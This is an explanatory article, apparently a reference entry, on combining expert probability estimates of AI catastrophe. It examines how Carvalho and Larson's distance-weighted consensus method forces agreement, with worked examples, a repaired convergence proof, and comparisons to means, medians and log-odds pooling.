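# Does distance-weighted consensus with quadratic scoring make experts on AI catastrophe agree too soon?

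## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and the problem of combining them

Most estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe come from asking people who study the subject, and those people disagree. In October 2024, six members of Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The figures predate two years of fast progress in AI, but Samotsvety published every answer, so anyone can combine them again.

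A minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety will probably ask for one number. The six answers have an average of 17.3% and a median of 13%, and Samotsvety's own summary figure is 9.7%. Each is defensible, but the minister couldn't tell from any of them that one forecaster thinks the risk is forty times as large as another does.

Statisticians and computer scientists have devised many ways to combine several probabilities into one. In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) proposed a procedure in which experts repeatedly average their probabilities with those of the others, giving more weight to opinions closer to their own, until they all hold the same number. No published study seems to have applied it to AI risk. Whether it would suit that subject depends on what the experts disagree about and whether the procedure resolves their disagreement or only hides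 it.

### Why ask experts at all

For many hazards, a forecaster can start from a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past. For natural pandemics, Samotsvety's forecasters counted four large enough in the last hundred years. This gave a 4% chance each year, and a chance of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 33.5%, of at least one in a decade. They then adjusted down for better medicine and up for globalisation, and ended between 10% and 30%.

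No such count exists for AI, so one forecaster built an estimate from guesses: a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not. That gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40, which matches the highest answer on the panel. Halving both guesses about deaths would halve the result, and there is no record of past cases to show which version is better. Another forecaster admitted that their own estimate swung between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range.

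A base rate doesn't guarantee agreement. For a US civil war with a million deaths in a year, two forecasters started from a rate of roughly one civil war in 300 years, yet the panel's estimates still ranged from 0.05% to 3%. Forecasters again had to judge how likely a war was to kill a million people in one year.

Carvalho and Larson give the standard reason for consulting experts, which is that statistical methods need historical data, and where the data are missing, only opinions are left. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected public estimates ranging from about 10% to 99.99%, the figure given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the people who give such estimates put little trust in them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". If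 Hinton is right, the most useful result of a survey of experts may be the width of the range, because it shows how little anybody knows.

### Different events under one name

Experts disagree partly because "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning in this literature, so they are answering different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used a Delphi study, an anonymous survey run in rounds, in which experts see their peers' answers and reasons and may revise their own. They defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel's average probability of such harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

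The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much higher threshold for catastrophe. It repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. In the May–June 2026 round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The median expert also gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. A loss of a little over $100 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues and as a "major harm event" for the institute.

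A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so an expert can consistently give 10% to such a disaster and a small fraction of 1% to extinction. People who talk casually about "p(doom)", the probability of doom, often don't say which of the two they mean.

Timeline estimates are a different kind of forecast, giving dates when AI will reach some level of ability. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April–May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning, roughly, affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The question needs both parts because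 "2050" can't be averaged with "never". An expert may also expect such AI soon and think it safe, so a narrow range of dates is little evidence of agreement on risk.

### Pools, means and medians

A *probability opinion* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, that add up to 1. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster who says 10% holds the opinion (0.10, 0.90). A *linear opinion pool* is a weighted average of several people's opinions:

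pooled opinion = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here f₁ is the first expert's opinion, w₁ is the weight it receives, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With equal weights, the pool is the ordinary *mean*. The *median* is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the two middle answers when the panel has an even number of experts. For AI, Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds instead of the mean or the median. It converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied the six odds together, took the sixth root, and converted the result back into a probability.

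These rules differ in whom they listen to. The table recomputes the Samotsvety figure after changing one forecaster's answer at a time.

| Merging rule | Published answers | Lowest answer 0.01% instead of 1% | Highest answer 80% instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 17.2% | 24.0% |
| Median | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 4.8% | 12.7% |

The mean barely changes when a sceptic's forecast drops from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, but it jumps when the most worried forecaster becomes more worried. The median stays the same in both cases. The geometric mean of odds can fall by half when one sceptic becomes much more sceptical. Choosing a rule therefore involves a judgement about whose dissent matters. Different choices also make surveys harder to compare, since Saeri and colleagues report panel means for catastrophic harm, while the Forecasting Research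 Institute reports medians.

Readers can also mistake the error margin on a mean for the *spread*, which is how far apart the experts' estimates lie. For "dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest average, Saeri and colleagues give a mean of 21.5% with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows roughly how much the average might change if different experts were sampled. It does not mean that most experts answered between 17% and 26%, because a large panel's mean can be estimated precisely even when its members disagree widely.

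The single number is then repeated without its caveats. Saeri and colleagues note that their means "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks above or below the 10% threshold. They add that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, "likely triggering" compulsory safeguards. The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, changes "many" frameworks to "most established" ones and omits the word "likely".

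### Scoring a forecast

Opinions are cheap, so organisers of forecasting contests pay for accuracy. The *quadratic score* rewards a probability forecast according to its squared error once the outcome is in. The better-known Brier score is the same rule written as a penalty. In Carvalho and Larson's notation the reward is

R = 2f(e) − Σf²

where f(e) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and Σf² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

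Carvalho and Larson tested their method on predictions of American football games. Suppose a contestant gives the home team a 70% chance of winning. If it wins, R = 1.4 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82. If it loses, R = 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02. The contest that supplied their data multiplied this score by 200 and subtracted 100, so the contestant gains 64 points if the home team wins and loses 96 if it doesn't. A contestant who believes the 70% figure can expect to gain 0.7 × 64 − 0.3 × 96 = 16 points.

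Suppose the same contestant, whose true belief is still 70%, announces 90% to look bold. A win now adds 96 points and a defeat subtracts 224, so the expected gain is zero. Announcing 50% to be safe also has an expected gain of zero. The rule is called *strictly proper* because reporting one's true belief, whatever that belief is, gives a higher expected score than any other report.

All of this requires the question to *resolve*, meaning that its true answer becomes known, so that someone can compute the scores. A question about a football game resolves the same day. Samotsvety's question resolves in 2034 at the latest, and the Forecasting Research Institute's longest-range questions resolve in 2100.

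### Merging by calculation and merging by interaction

An organiser with six answers can pool them by calculation, which always produces a number. The experts need not meet, and nobody changes their mind. Alternatively, the organiser can bring the experts together, in a room or through an exchange of written reasons, and hope that their opinions move closer. Carvalho and Larson point out that such interactive methods usually come with no conditions under which the experts will agree, or even under which the rounds should stop.

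This reference will call the Carvalho–Larson procedure distance-weighted updating. Carvalho and Larson write that it "works as if the experts were continuously updating their opinions", but it is a calculation, and the organiser can run every round on a laptop without the experts taking part. A reader who sees the result called a "consensus" may well imagine that the experts talked to one another.

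### Agreement that comes too soon

*Premature agreement* means a fall in the reported spread that neither new information nor greater accuracy justifies. Suppose Samotsvety published a second set of AI figures a month after the first, and the range had shrunk from 1–40% to 9–12%. At least three different sequences of events could explain the change.

The forecasters might have persuaded one another. One was unsure whether wars caused by AI counted towards the AI question, while the forecaster who reached 40% by multiplication assumed that they did. Settling that point would bring some answers closer for a good reason, and Saeri and colleagues defend the Delphi method partly because it removes such "artificial disagreement". Arguments and evidence can also narrow the range legitimately, but a persuasive but wrong argument will narrow it just as well, making the agreement premature even though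 everyone is sincere.

Or the forecasters might have conformed. The one at 1% sees colleagues at 10% and 16%, dislikes standing out, and writes 9%. Carvalho and Larson cite earlier work by Daniel Friedman, in which experts with a reputation to protect tend to forecast near the likely consensus, while those still building one may exaggerate their differences from it. Abramson warned in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, an early review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that feedback can create pressure towards consensus even when the responses are anonymous.

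The last possibility is that the organiser didn't consult the forecasters again, but put their six original answers into a formula that moved them closer together and published the output as the panel's opinion. The forecasters who believed 1% and 40% still disagree as much as before.

From the published range alone, a minister could not tell whether apparent agreement came from persuasion, conformity or the arithmetic of pooling. That would take the original answers, the experts' reasons for changing them, and ideally a private follow-up question to each expert. Publishing a pooled figure is harmless if the individual answers appear beside it. The problem arises when the pooled figure replaces them and someone describes it as what the experts agree on.

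### DeGroot's repeated averaging

Distance-weighted updating descends from a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each expert learns everyone's opinion and replaces their own with a weighted average of them all, using weights that reflect how much they trust each person, including themselves. They then repeat the process with the same weights. Suppose Ann starts at 10% and gives herself a weight of 0.8 and Bob 0.2, while Bob starts at 40% and weights them equally. After one round, Ann is at 16% and Bob at 25%. After two, they are at 17.8% and 20.5%, and they eventually converge on about 18.6%, which is closer to Ann's starting opinion because she gives her own opinion more weight than Bob gives his. In matrix form, if F holds the starting opinions and P the weights, the opinions after t rounds are PᵗF. DeGroot proved that a group reaches consensus if, after some number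 of rounds, at least one expert's starting opinion has positive weight in everyone's current opinion.

The experts receive no new evidence between rounds. By the second round Bob's opinion already contains some of Ann's, so when she averages with him again she is partly averaging in her own earlier opinion. For this reason, a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the procedure "typically not well-founded" as a model of rational learning, though still useful. The procedure has also described real groups poorly. Abramson reports an experiment by Herbert Moskowitz and Steve Bajgier in which people in panel discussions or Delphi groups estimated quantities such as the share of Purdue University students on academic probation. DeGroot's constant weights did not predict how the groups converged. The weights shifted from round to round, at least early on, and members who gave narrow ranges for their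 own estimates seemed to get more weight. Models that based a member's weight on the narrowness of that range predicted the results considerably better. Carvalho and Larson also let the weights change, but they base them on the distance between experts' opinions.

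## How distance-weighted updating works and why it always ends in agreement

In DeGroot's model, experts set the weights by saying how much they trust each colleague. Carvalho and Larson object that experts may want to change their weights once they see what the others think, or how much the others have changed their opinions. Experts also can't set weights without seeing their colleagues' names or opinions, which is awkward when the subject is sensitive. Distance-weighted updating avoids both problems by calculating the weights from the opinions. It assumes that experts prefer opinions close to their own, and Carvalho and Larson defend that assumption with the quadratic score.

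### The algorithm

The organiser collects one opinion from each expert and picks a small positive number, *epsilon* (ε). A computer then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the distance D between every two opinions. D is the root-mean-square difference: take the difference between the two experts' probabilities for each outcome, square it, average the squares over all the outcomes, and take the square root.
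2. Turn each distance into a raw weight, 1/(ε + D).
3. For each expert, divide the raw weights by their total, so that they sum to 1.
4. Replace each expert's opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions, including the expert's own.

On a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities, so experts at 90% and 5% are 0.85 apart. An expert's distance from their own opinion is zero, so the raw weight they give it is 1/ε, the largest possible. The only reason Carvalho and Larson give for including ε is that it prevents division by zero in this case. But ε also keeps every weight above zero, however far apart two experts are, and the guarantee of agreement depends on that.

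### A worked example

Carvalho and Larson illustrate the method with ε = 0.01 and three experts, who put the probability of an event at 90%, 5% and 20%. The expert at 90% gives their own opinion a raw weight of 1/0.01 = 100, the 5% opinion a weight of 1/0.86 ≈ 1.16, and the 20% opinion a weight of 1/0.71 ≈ 1.41. Dividing each weight by the total gives 97.5%, 1.1% and 1.4%. The expert's new opinion is therefore 88.1%, less than two percentage points below the old one.

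The expert at 5% rises to 6.8%. The expert at 20% has one colleague above and one below, and hardly moves. The table continues the calculation.

| After round | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 85.0 points |
| 1 | 88.1% | 6.8% | 20.0% | 81.3 points |
| 3 | 84.2% | 10.3% | 20.2% | 73.9 points |
| 10 | 70.9% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 50.2 points |
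| 20 | 52.4% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 26.5 points |
| 30 | 35.8% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 5.4 points |
| 36 | 31.75% | 31.75% | 31.75% | 0.0 points |

The plain mean of the three original answers is 38.33%, more than six points above the final figure. The final figure is lower because experts 2 and 3 nearly agree by round 10. In most later rounds, expert 1 moves almost two points towards the pair, while the pair moves only about half a point towards expert 1, so the three agree on a figure much closer to where the pair began.

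Carvalho and Larson prove as a corollary that all the weights end up equal, here at one third each, and they describe the result as one where "all opinions are equally weighted". But the weights become equal only as the opinions become identical, and by then any set of weights would give the same number. The consensus can therefore differ from the equally weighted average of the original opinions, which here is 38.33%.

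### Agreement without a change of mind

The experts take no part in these rounds, so the first expert in the example may well still believe 90% when the computer prints 31.75%. Carvalho's doctoral thesis, *Advancements in the Elicitation and Aggregation of Private Information* (2014), describes the algorithm as "simulating interactions between agents".

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, distinguish consensus, in which every member of a group adopts the final view as their own, from compromise, in which members accept a procedure but privately keep their original views. By that standard, distance-weighted updating yields at most a compromise, and only if the experts agreed to the procedure beforehand.

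The philosopher Keith Lehrer, who developed a version of DeGroot's model with Carl Wagner, argued that the calculation shows where reasonable experts would end up. An expert who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which Lehrer considered dogmatic. If the expert does average and some disagreement remains, the same reasoning calls for averaging again, until the disagreement is gone.

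Martini and colleagues have some sympathy with this, because it is uncomfortable to keep disagreeing with someone whose judgement you trust, and averaging is one way to end the disagreement. But they point out that an expert who respects a colleague's opinion is not obliged to keep averaging with it. After some rounds the experts have taken all the relevant information into account, and more averaging would only introduce bias and "reward stubbornness".

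The objection seems even stronger against distance-weighted updating, because Lehrer and Wagner's weights at least represent respect for a colleague's expertise. In the example, expert 1's weight on expert 3 rises from 1.4% in the first round to 33% in the last, although expert 1 has learned nothing about expert 3's competence. The weight rises because the computer moves the two opinions closer together, and it then uses the higher weight to move them closer still.

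### The theorem and a gap in its proof

Carvalho and Larson's main theorem is that the experts' opinions, whatever they were at the start, converge to a single opinion as the number of rounds grows without limit. They prove this by tracking the largest gap between any two experts' opinions, which on a yes-or-no question is the highest probability minus the lowest.

They compare how two experts distribute their weights. For each opinion on the panel, take the smaller of the weights that the two experts give it, then add these up. The total is the overlap between the two experts. In the first round of the example, experts 1 and 2 have an overlap of about 0.036, the smallest of any pair. Two experts who average the same opinions with partly the same weights must end up partly in the same place, and this gives the inequality

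new largest gap ≤ (1 − smallest overlap) × old largest gap

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.964 × 85, or 81.9 points, and the actual gap after one round is 81.3.

So the gap never grows, and it can't fall below zero. Carvalho and Larson cite a standard theorem, that a decreasing sequence with a lower bound has a limit, and conclude that the limit here is zero. That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because a gap that keeps shrinking could level off at, for example, 15 points. The error is in both the preprint and the version in the proceedings of the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

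A small example shows how this could happen. Ann's estimate stays at 10%. Bob starts at 40% and gives Ann's opinion a weight of 1/4 in the first round, then 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The gap between them goes from 30 points to 22.5, 20, 18.75 and 18. It shrinks in every round but never falls below 15 points, so Bob's estimate approaches 25%. The pattern of weights comes from *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), which uses it to show what can happen when positions harden. If Bob's weights on Ann shrink more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap does close.

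Keeping every weight above zero doesn't guarantee agreement either. Suppose Ann is also willing to move, and each gives the other a weight of 1/8, then 1/18, then 1/32, and so on, half of Bob's earlier weights. Every weight is positive, but the gap shrinks exactly as it did before and never falls below 15 points.

Agreement depends on how fast the weights shrink. Under the general condition in Lorenz (2007), *Convergence of products of stochastic matrices with positive diagonals*, lower bounds on the weights, accumulated over blocks of rounds, must add up to infinity. Bounds of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meet this condition because their sum grows without limit, but bounds of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … do not, because their sum never exceeds 0.65.

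### Repairing the proof

Carvalho and Larson's theorem is nonetheless true, and epsilon supplies the missing step. No two opinions can be more than 1 apart, so every raw weight is at least 1/(1 + ε). No raw weight can exceed 1/ε, so the raw weights of an expert on a panel of n add up to at most n/ε. Dividing the smallest possible raw weight by the largest possible total gives a minimum for every weight in every round:

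weight ≥ ε / (n(1 + ε))

Any two experts therefore overlap by at least this amount on each of the n opinions, and by at least ε/(1 + ε) in total. Putting that into Carvalho and Larson's own inequality gives

new largest gap ≤ old largest gap / (1 + ε)

When ε = 0.01, each round leaves at most 99.01% of the gap. This percentage is the same in every round, so the gap must go to zero, which the original argument had not established. The guarantee does not depend on the number of experts. It also holds for questions with more than two possible outcomes, because Hegselmann and Krause prove the same kind of inequality for opinions that consist of several numbers.

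This kind of argument is well known in the study of repeated averaging. *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* (2013) uses a similar minimum on the weights to derive the rate of convergence in an earlier theorem by Luc Moreau.

The guarantee allows up to 447 rounds to bring the example's 85-point gap below one point, but the actual calculation takes 34. The simplest possible panel shows why the method is so much faster than its worst case.

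### Two experts

Take Ann at 10% and Bob at 40% again, this time with distance-weighted updating, and call the gap between them d. Each has a raw weight of 1/ε for their own opinion and 1/(ε + d) for the other's. After step 3, the weight that each gives the other is

w = ε / (2ε + d)

Ann moves up by w × d and Bob moves down by the same amount, so the new gap is d − 2wd, which simplifies to

new gap = d² / (2ε + d)

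With ε = 0.01, the 30-point gap shrinks to 28.1 points after one round, 26.3 after two and 24.4 after three. It is still 11.8 points after ten rounds and 1.4 after seventeen, then collapses to 0.56, 0.12 and 0.007 points over the next three. Ann and Bob always move by equal amounts, so they meet at 25%, the plain mean, whatever the value of ε.

While the gap is much larger than ε, it shrinks by roughly 2ε a round, or two points here, almost regardless of its size. Each expert gives the other a weight of roughly ε/d, where d is the distance between their opinions, and so moves by about ε. If Bob were 80 points away from Ann instead of 20, she would give him about a quarter of the weight, but he would still move her by about one point. In the method Carvalho and Larson describe, experts discount distant opinions by giving them less weight, but in any one round a distant colleague still shifts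 an expert's opinion about as far as a nearer one does, as long as both are many epsilons away.

Small gaps, by contrast, close almost at once, and in practice epsilon determines which gaps count as small. A gap exactly as wide as epsilon falls to a third of its size in one round. A gap d well below epsilon shrinks to about d²/(2ε).

### Choosing epsilon

Carvalho and Larson set epsilon to 0.01 in their example and to 0.0001 when they test the method on football forecasts, and they give no reason for either value. Ann and Bob come within a tenth of a point of each other after 20 rounds with the larger value and after about 1,500 with the smaller. The next table repeats the three-expert example with four values of epsilon.

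| Epsilon | Largest gap after three rounds | Rounds until the gap is below one point | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 points | 3 | 36.5% |
| 0.1 | 24.1 points | 6 | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 73.9 points | 34 | 31.75% |
| 0.0001 | 84.9 points | about 2,900 | 31.0% |

With three experts, epsilon affects the answer as well as the speed. If epsilon is very large, the distances hardly matter, so the weights are nearly equal and the method gives roughly the plain mean of 38.33% in a single round. As epsilon shrinks, the result moves towards 31%. This seven-point range is small compared with the original disagreement of 85 points, but the organiser can't use the experts' answers to decide which result in the range to choose.

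The wording of the question can have a similar effect, because the distance formula averages over the number of outcomes. Suppose the organiser adds a third option that every expert considers impossible. Every distance shrinks by about 18%, even though the experts' beliefs haven't changed. This has the same effect on the weights as raising epsilon by 22%.

An organiser could publish epsilon with the result, or report results for several values. That would address the arbitrary choice of epsilon, but every value would still lead to full agreement.

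### Agreement is an assumption of the model

Researchers who model how opinions spread have long known that repeated averaging easily ends in unanimity. Robert Abelson found in 1964 that agreement was inevitable in a wide class of such models, even if people with very different opinions influence each other less. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the lasting divisions found in real communities. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes a later model by Pan in which the weights also depend on the current distance between opinions, and the result is again typically a consensus.

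One answer to Abelson's question is to let some weights be exactly zero. In Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model, people ignore anyone whose opinion is further from their own than a fixed threshold, and average everyone else equally. With a threshold of 20 points, the two lower of Carvalho and Larson's three experts meet at 12.5% after one round, while the first stays at 90% permanently. Under distance-weighted updating, the same starting answers led all three to agree on 31.75%. Neither model uses any information about which expert is right or why they disagree.

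The split depends on the weights being exactly zero. *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) reports a simulation in which a threshold of 15 points left several separate clusters of opinion. When people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of listening to someone beyond the threshold, the clusters eventually merged into one. Lasting clusters returned when people could also occasionally switch to a random opinion, as if influenced from outside the group. Distance-weighted updating has no outside influences, and epsilon guarantees that everyone always gives everyone else a little weight.

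The agreement at the end of distance-weighted updating is therefore no evidence that the experts' views have anything in common. The theorem holds for any starting opinions, so an organiser could know that the panel would be unanimous before asking the experts anything. They will end up agreeing even if they have strong evidence on opposite sides, misunderstood the question in different ways, or picked numbers at random.

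### When to stop

Carvalho and Larson fault interactive methods for not saying when the rounds should end, but their own algorithm loops "to ∞" and has no stopping rule either. This doesn't affect the final opinion in theory, since it is a mathematical limit, but anyone running the algorithm has to stop it at some point, and a slow process may look settled long before it is. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues met this problem in another version of their model, in which the chance of listening to someone fell steeply with distance. When they stopped the simulations after 5,000 steps, some still showed a range of opinions. They ran twenty more with no time limit, and all twenty reached consensus, after about 30,000 steps on average.

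Stopping early matters just as much with three experts. Suppose an organiser sets epsilon to 0.01 and stops after three rounds, about as many as busy experts might sit through. The opinions in Carvalho and Larson's example are then 84%, 10% and 20%, so the organiser would report a deeply divided panel. If the organiser instead let the program run to the end, they would report unanimity at 31.75%. With the same initial answers but epsilon set to 1, they would report unanimity at 36.5% after three rounds.

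## What the method does to minority views and small probabilities

Two experts using distance-weighted updating always converge on the plain mean of their answers. Larger panels often split unevenly, with most members near the bottom of the scale and a few far above them, and the method then ends well away from the mean. There seem to be no published applications to any catastrophic risk, so the results below are calculations, some on invented panels and some on published figures.

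### Camp size counts twice

Suppose a majority of m experts hold one opinion and a minority of k experts hold another, with a gap of d between them. An expert in the majority is at distance zero from m opinions, including their own, and gives each a raw weight of 1/ε. The other k opinions each get 1/(ε + d). Multiplying the minority's share of the weight by the gap gives the distance that the expert moves in one round:

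majority's move = kεd / (md + (m + k)ε)

The minority's move follows the same formula with m and k swapped. While the gap is much larger than ε, the last term in the denominator hardly matters, so the majority moves by about kε/m and the minority by about mε/k. The majority therefore moves k²/m² times as far as the minority. The sizes are squared because a larger camp both pulls harder on the other side and holds its own members more firmly in place. The camps meet about k²/(m² + k²) of the way from the majority's opinion to the minority's.

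If eight experts start at 2% and two at 30%, the two move sixteen times as far as the eight. The panel therefore agrees on about 3.6%, one-seventeenth of the way from 2% to 30%, whereas the mean of the ten estimates is 7.6%. Running the method in full gives 3.7% when epsilon is 0.0001 and 4.2% when it is 0.01, because a larger epsilon makes the weights more equal as the two groups get close.

The next table varies the number of worried experts on a panel of ten. The column for distance-weighted updating assumes a very small epsilon.

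| Experts at 30% (the rest at 2%) | Mean | Distance-weighted updating | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 16% |

The rule does not depend on the gap d, so if the two worried experts had said 90% instead of 30%, they would still have moved the panel one-seventeenth of the way towards their estimate. Carvalho and Larson write that extreme predictions generally influence their method less because experts put less weight on distant opinions. On a panel with two camps, though, the minority loses influence mainly because it is small.

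The median, which surveys of AI risk commonly report, gives minority views even less weight. It stays at 2% whether one expert disagrees or four do. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The upper half of the answers must therefore have averaged at least 27%, which a reader could not infer from the median alone. Answers ranged even more widely in a 2022 forecasting tournament, according to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of 2030 at one in a million, and the highest answer was 10%.

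Because a camp's influence is proportional to the square of its size, the choice of whom to invite matters more than it would under a plain mean. Adding two more experts at 30% to the panel of ten more than doubles the distance-weighted result, from 3.6% to 7.6%, while the mean rises by about half, from 7.6% to 11.3%. Different invitations can produce very different panels. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, asked nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference between the two groups partly to self-selection, along with changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

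### Small probabilities look like agreement

The 2022 tournament also asked about AI risks by 2100. The median superforecaster gave human extinction caused by AI a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as high. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The table applies the two-expert formula to each pair of medians as if they were two experts' answers. Real panels would contain many answers on either side of these medians.

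| | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting answers | 0.38% and 3% | 2.13% and 12% |
| Ratio between them | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Starting gap | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |
| Gap after three rounds, epsilon 0.01 | 0.15 points | 5.1 points |
| Gap after three rounds, epsilon 0.0001 | 2.56 points | 9.81 points |
| Final probability | 1.7% | 7.1% |

With the larger epsilon, the eightfold disagreement about extinction almost vanishes in three rounds, while about half of the fivefold disagreement about catastrophe remains. This happens because the method measures distance in percentage points, which makes 0.38% and 3% as close as 50% and 52.6%. A minister would hardly consider 0.38% and 3% chances of extinction close, because in a world of eight billion people they amount to about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths.

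With the smaller epsilon, which Carvalho and Larson used for football, three rounds change almost nothing on either question. Reducing the extinction gap to 0.15 points would take about 125 rounds. After three rounds, an organiser could therefore report either near-agreement on extinction or almost the original disagreement, depending on the choice of epsilon.

The size of the probabilities also affects how much a minority counts. If every answer on the ten-expert panel is divided by a hundred, eight experts say 0.02% and two say 0.3%. The camps still differ by a factor of fifteen. But when epsilon is 0.01, the gap between them is smaller than epsilon, so all the weights are nearly equal and the panel ends at 0.070%, close to its mean of 0.076%. That result is 18% of the way from the majority's answer to the minority's, compared with 8% on the original panel with the same epsilon. So dissenters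 would count for more on a question about a very rare disaster than on one about a fairly likely one, even if the camps were the same size and differed by the same ratio.

### Distance in log-odds

An organiser could avoid some of this by changing the scale. The *log-odds* of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the log-odds version of distance-weighted updating, the organiser converts each answer to log-odds, measures distances and takes averages on that scale, and converts the result back into a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds by equal factors, so moving from 0.1% to 1% is about as large a step as moving from 1% to 9%.

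In log-odds, the tournament's two groups are further apart on extinction (a gap of 2.09) than on catastrophe (1.84), the reverse of the order in probabilities. If epsilon is again 0.01, three rounds bring the extinction answers only to 0.39% and 2.9%. They eventually meet at 1.1% instead of 1.7%, and the catastrophe answers meet at 5.2% instead of 7.1%. But an epsilon of 0.01 now means a change of about 1% in the odds instead of one percentage point, so the organiser has to choose epsilon again, with no better guide than before.

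Switching to log-odds doesn't give minorities more weight. The square rule comes from the weights and applies on any scale, so two worried experts among ten still move the result only one-seventeenth of the way from the majority's estimate to theirs. If those two are at 30% and the other eight at 2%, the log-odds result is only 2.4%. A sceptical minority changes the probability more. With eight experts at 30% and two at 2%, the ordinary method gives 28.4% and the log-odds version 26.4%.

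Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, and some forecasters in the tournament answered zero. The organiser would have to replace such answers. In their football test, Carvalho and Larson changed 0 to 0.01 and 1 to 0.99 for a rival method that also could not handle certainty. That is harmless for football, but a floor of 1% would be higher than the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk.

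Forecasters disagree about whether to use probabilities or log-odds. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that log-odds have no limits, so one unreliable source can move their average by any amount. Suppose nine experts say 2% and a tenth says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the plain average on the log-odds scale, falls to 0.19%. The objection has less force against the log-odds version of distance-weighted updating. Its result falls only to 1.5%, because a lone expert has so little influence.

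The essay's other main complaint is that averaging log-odds can break the rule that probabilities add up to 1. Its example has three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, a total of 97.5%. A commenter replied that the organiser can rescale the results to add up to 100%. The essay's author answered that the forecast for one outcome would then depend on which other questions the organiser had asked.

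In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give a reason to distrust the plain mean for probabilities near 0% or 100%. An expert who believes 1% can report a number many points too high but at most one point too low, so random errors push the mean towards 50%. They don't push the median that way or, arguably, the average of the log-odds. Machine-learning researchers also have to choose how to combine predictions from several neural networks, and Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) still describe the choice as an open question.

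### Why an organiser might discount outliers

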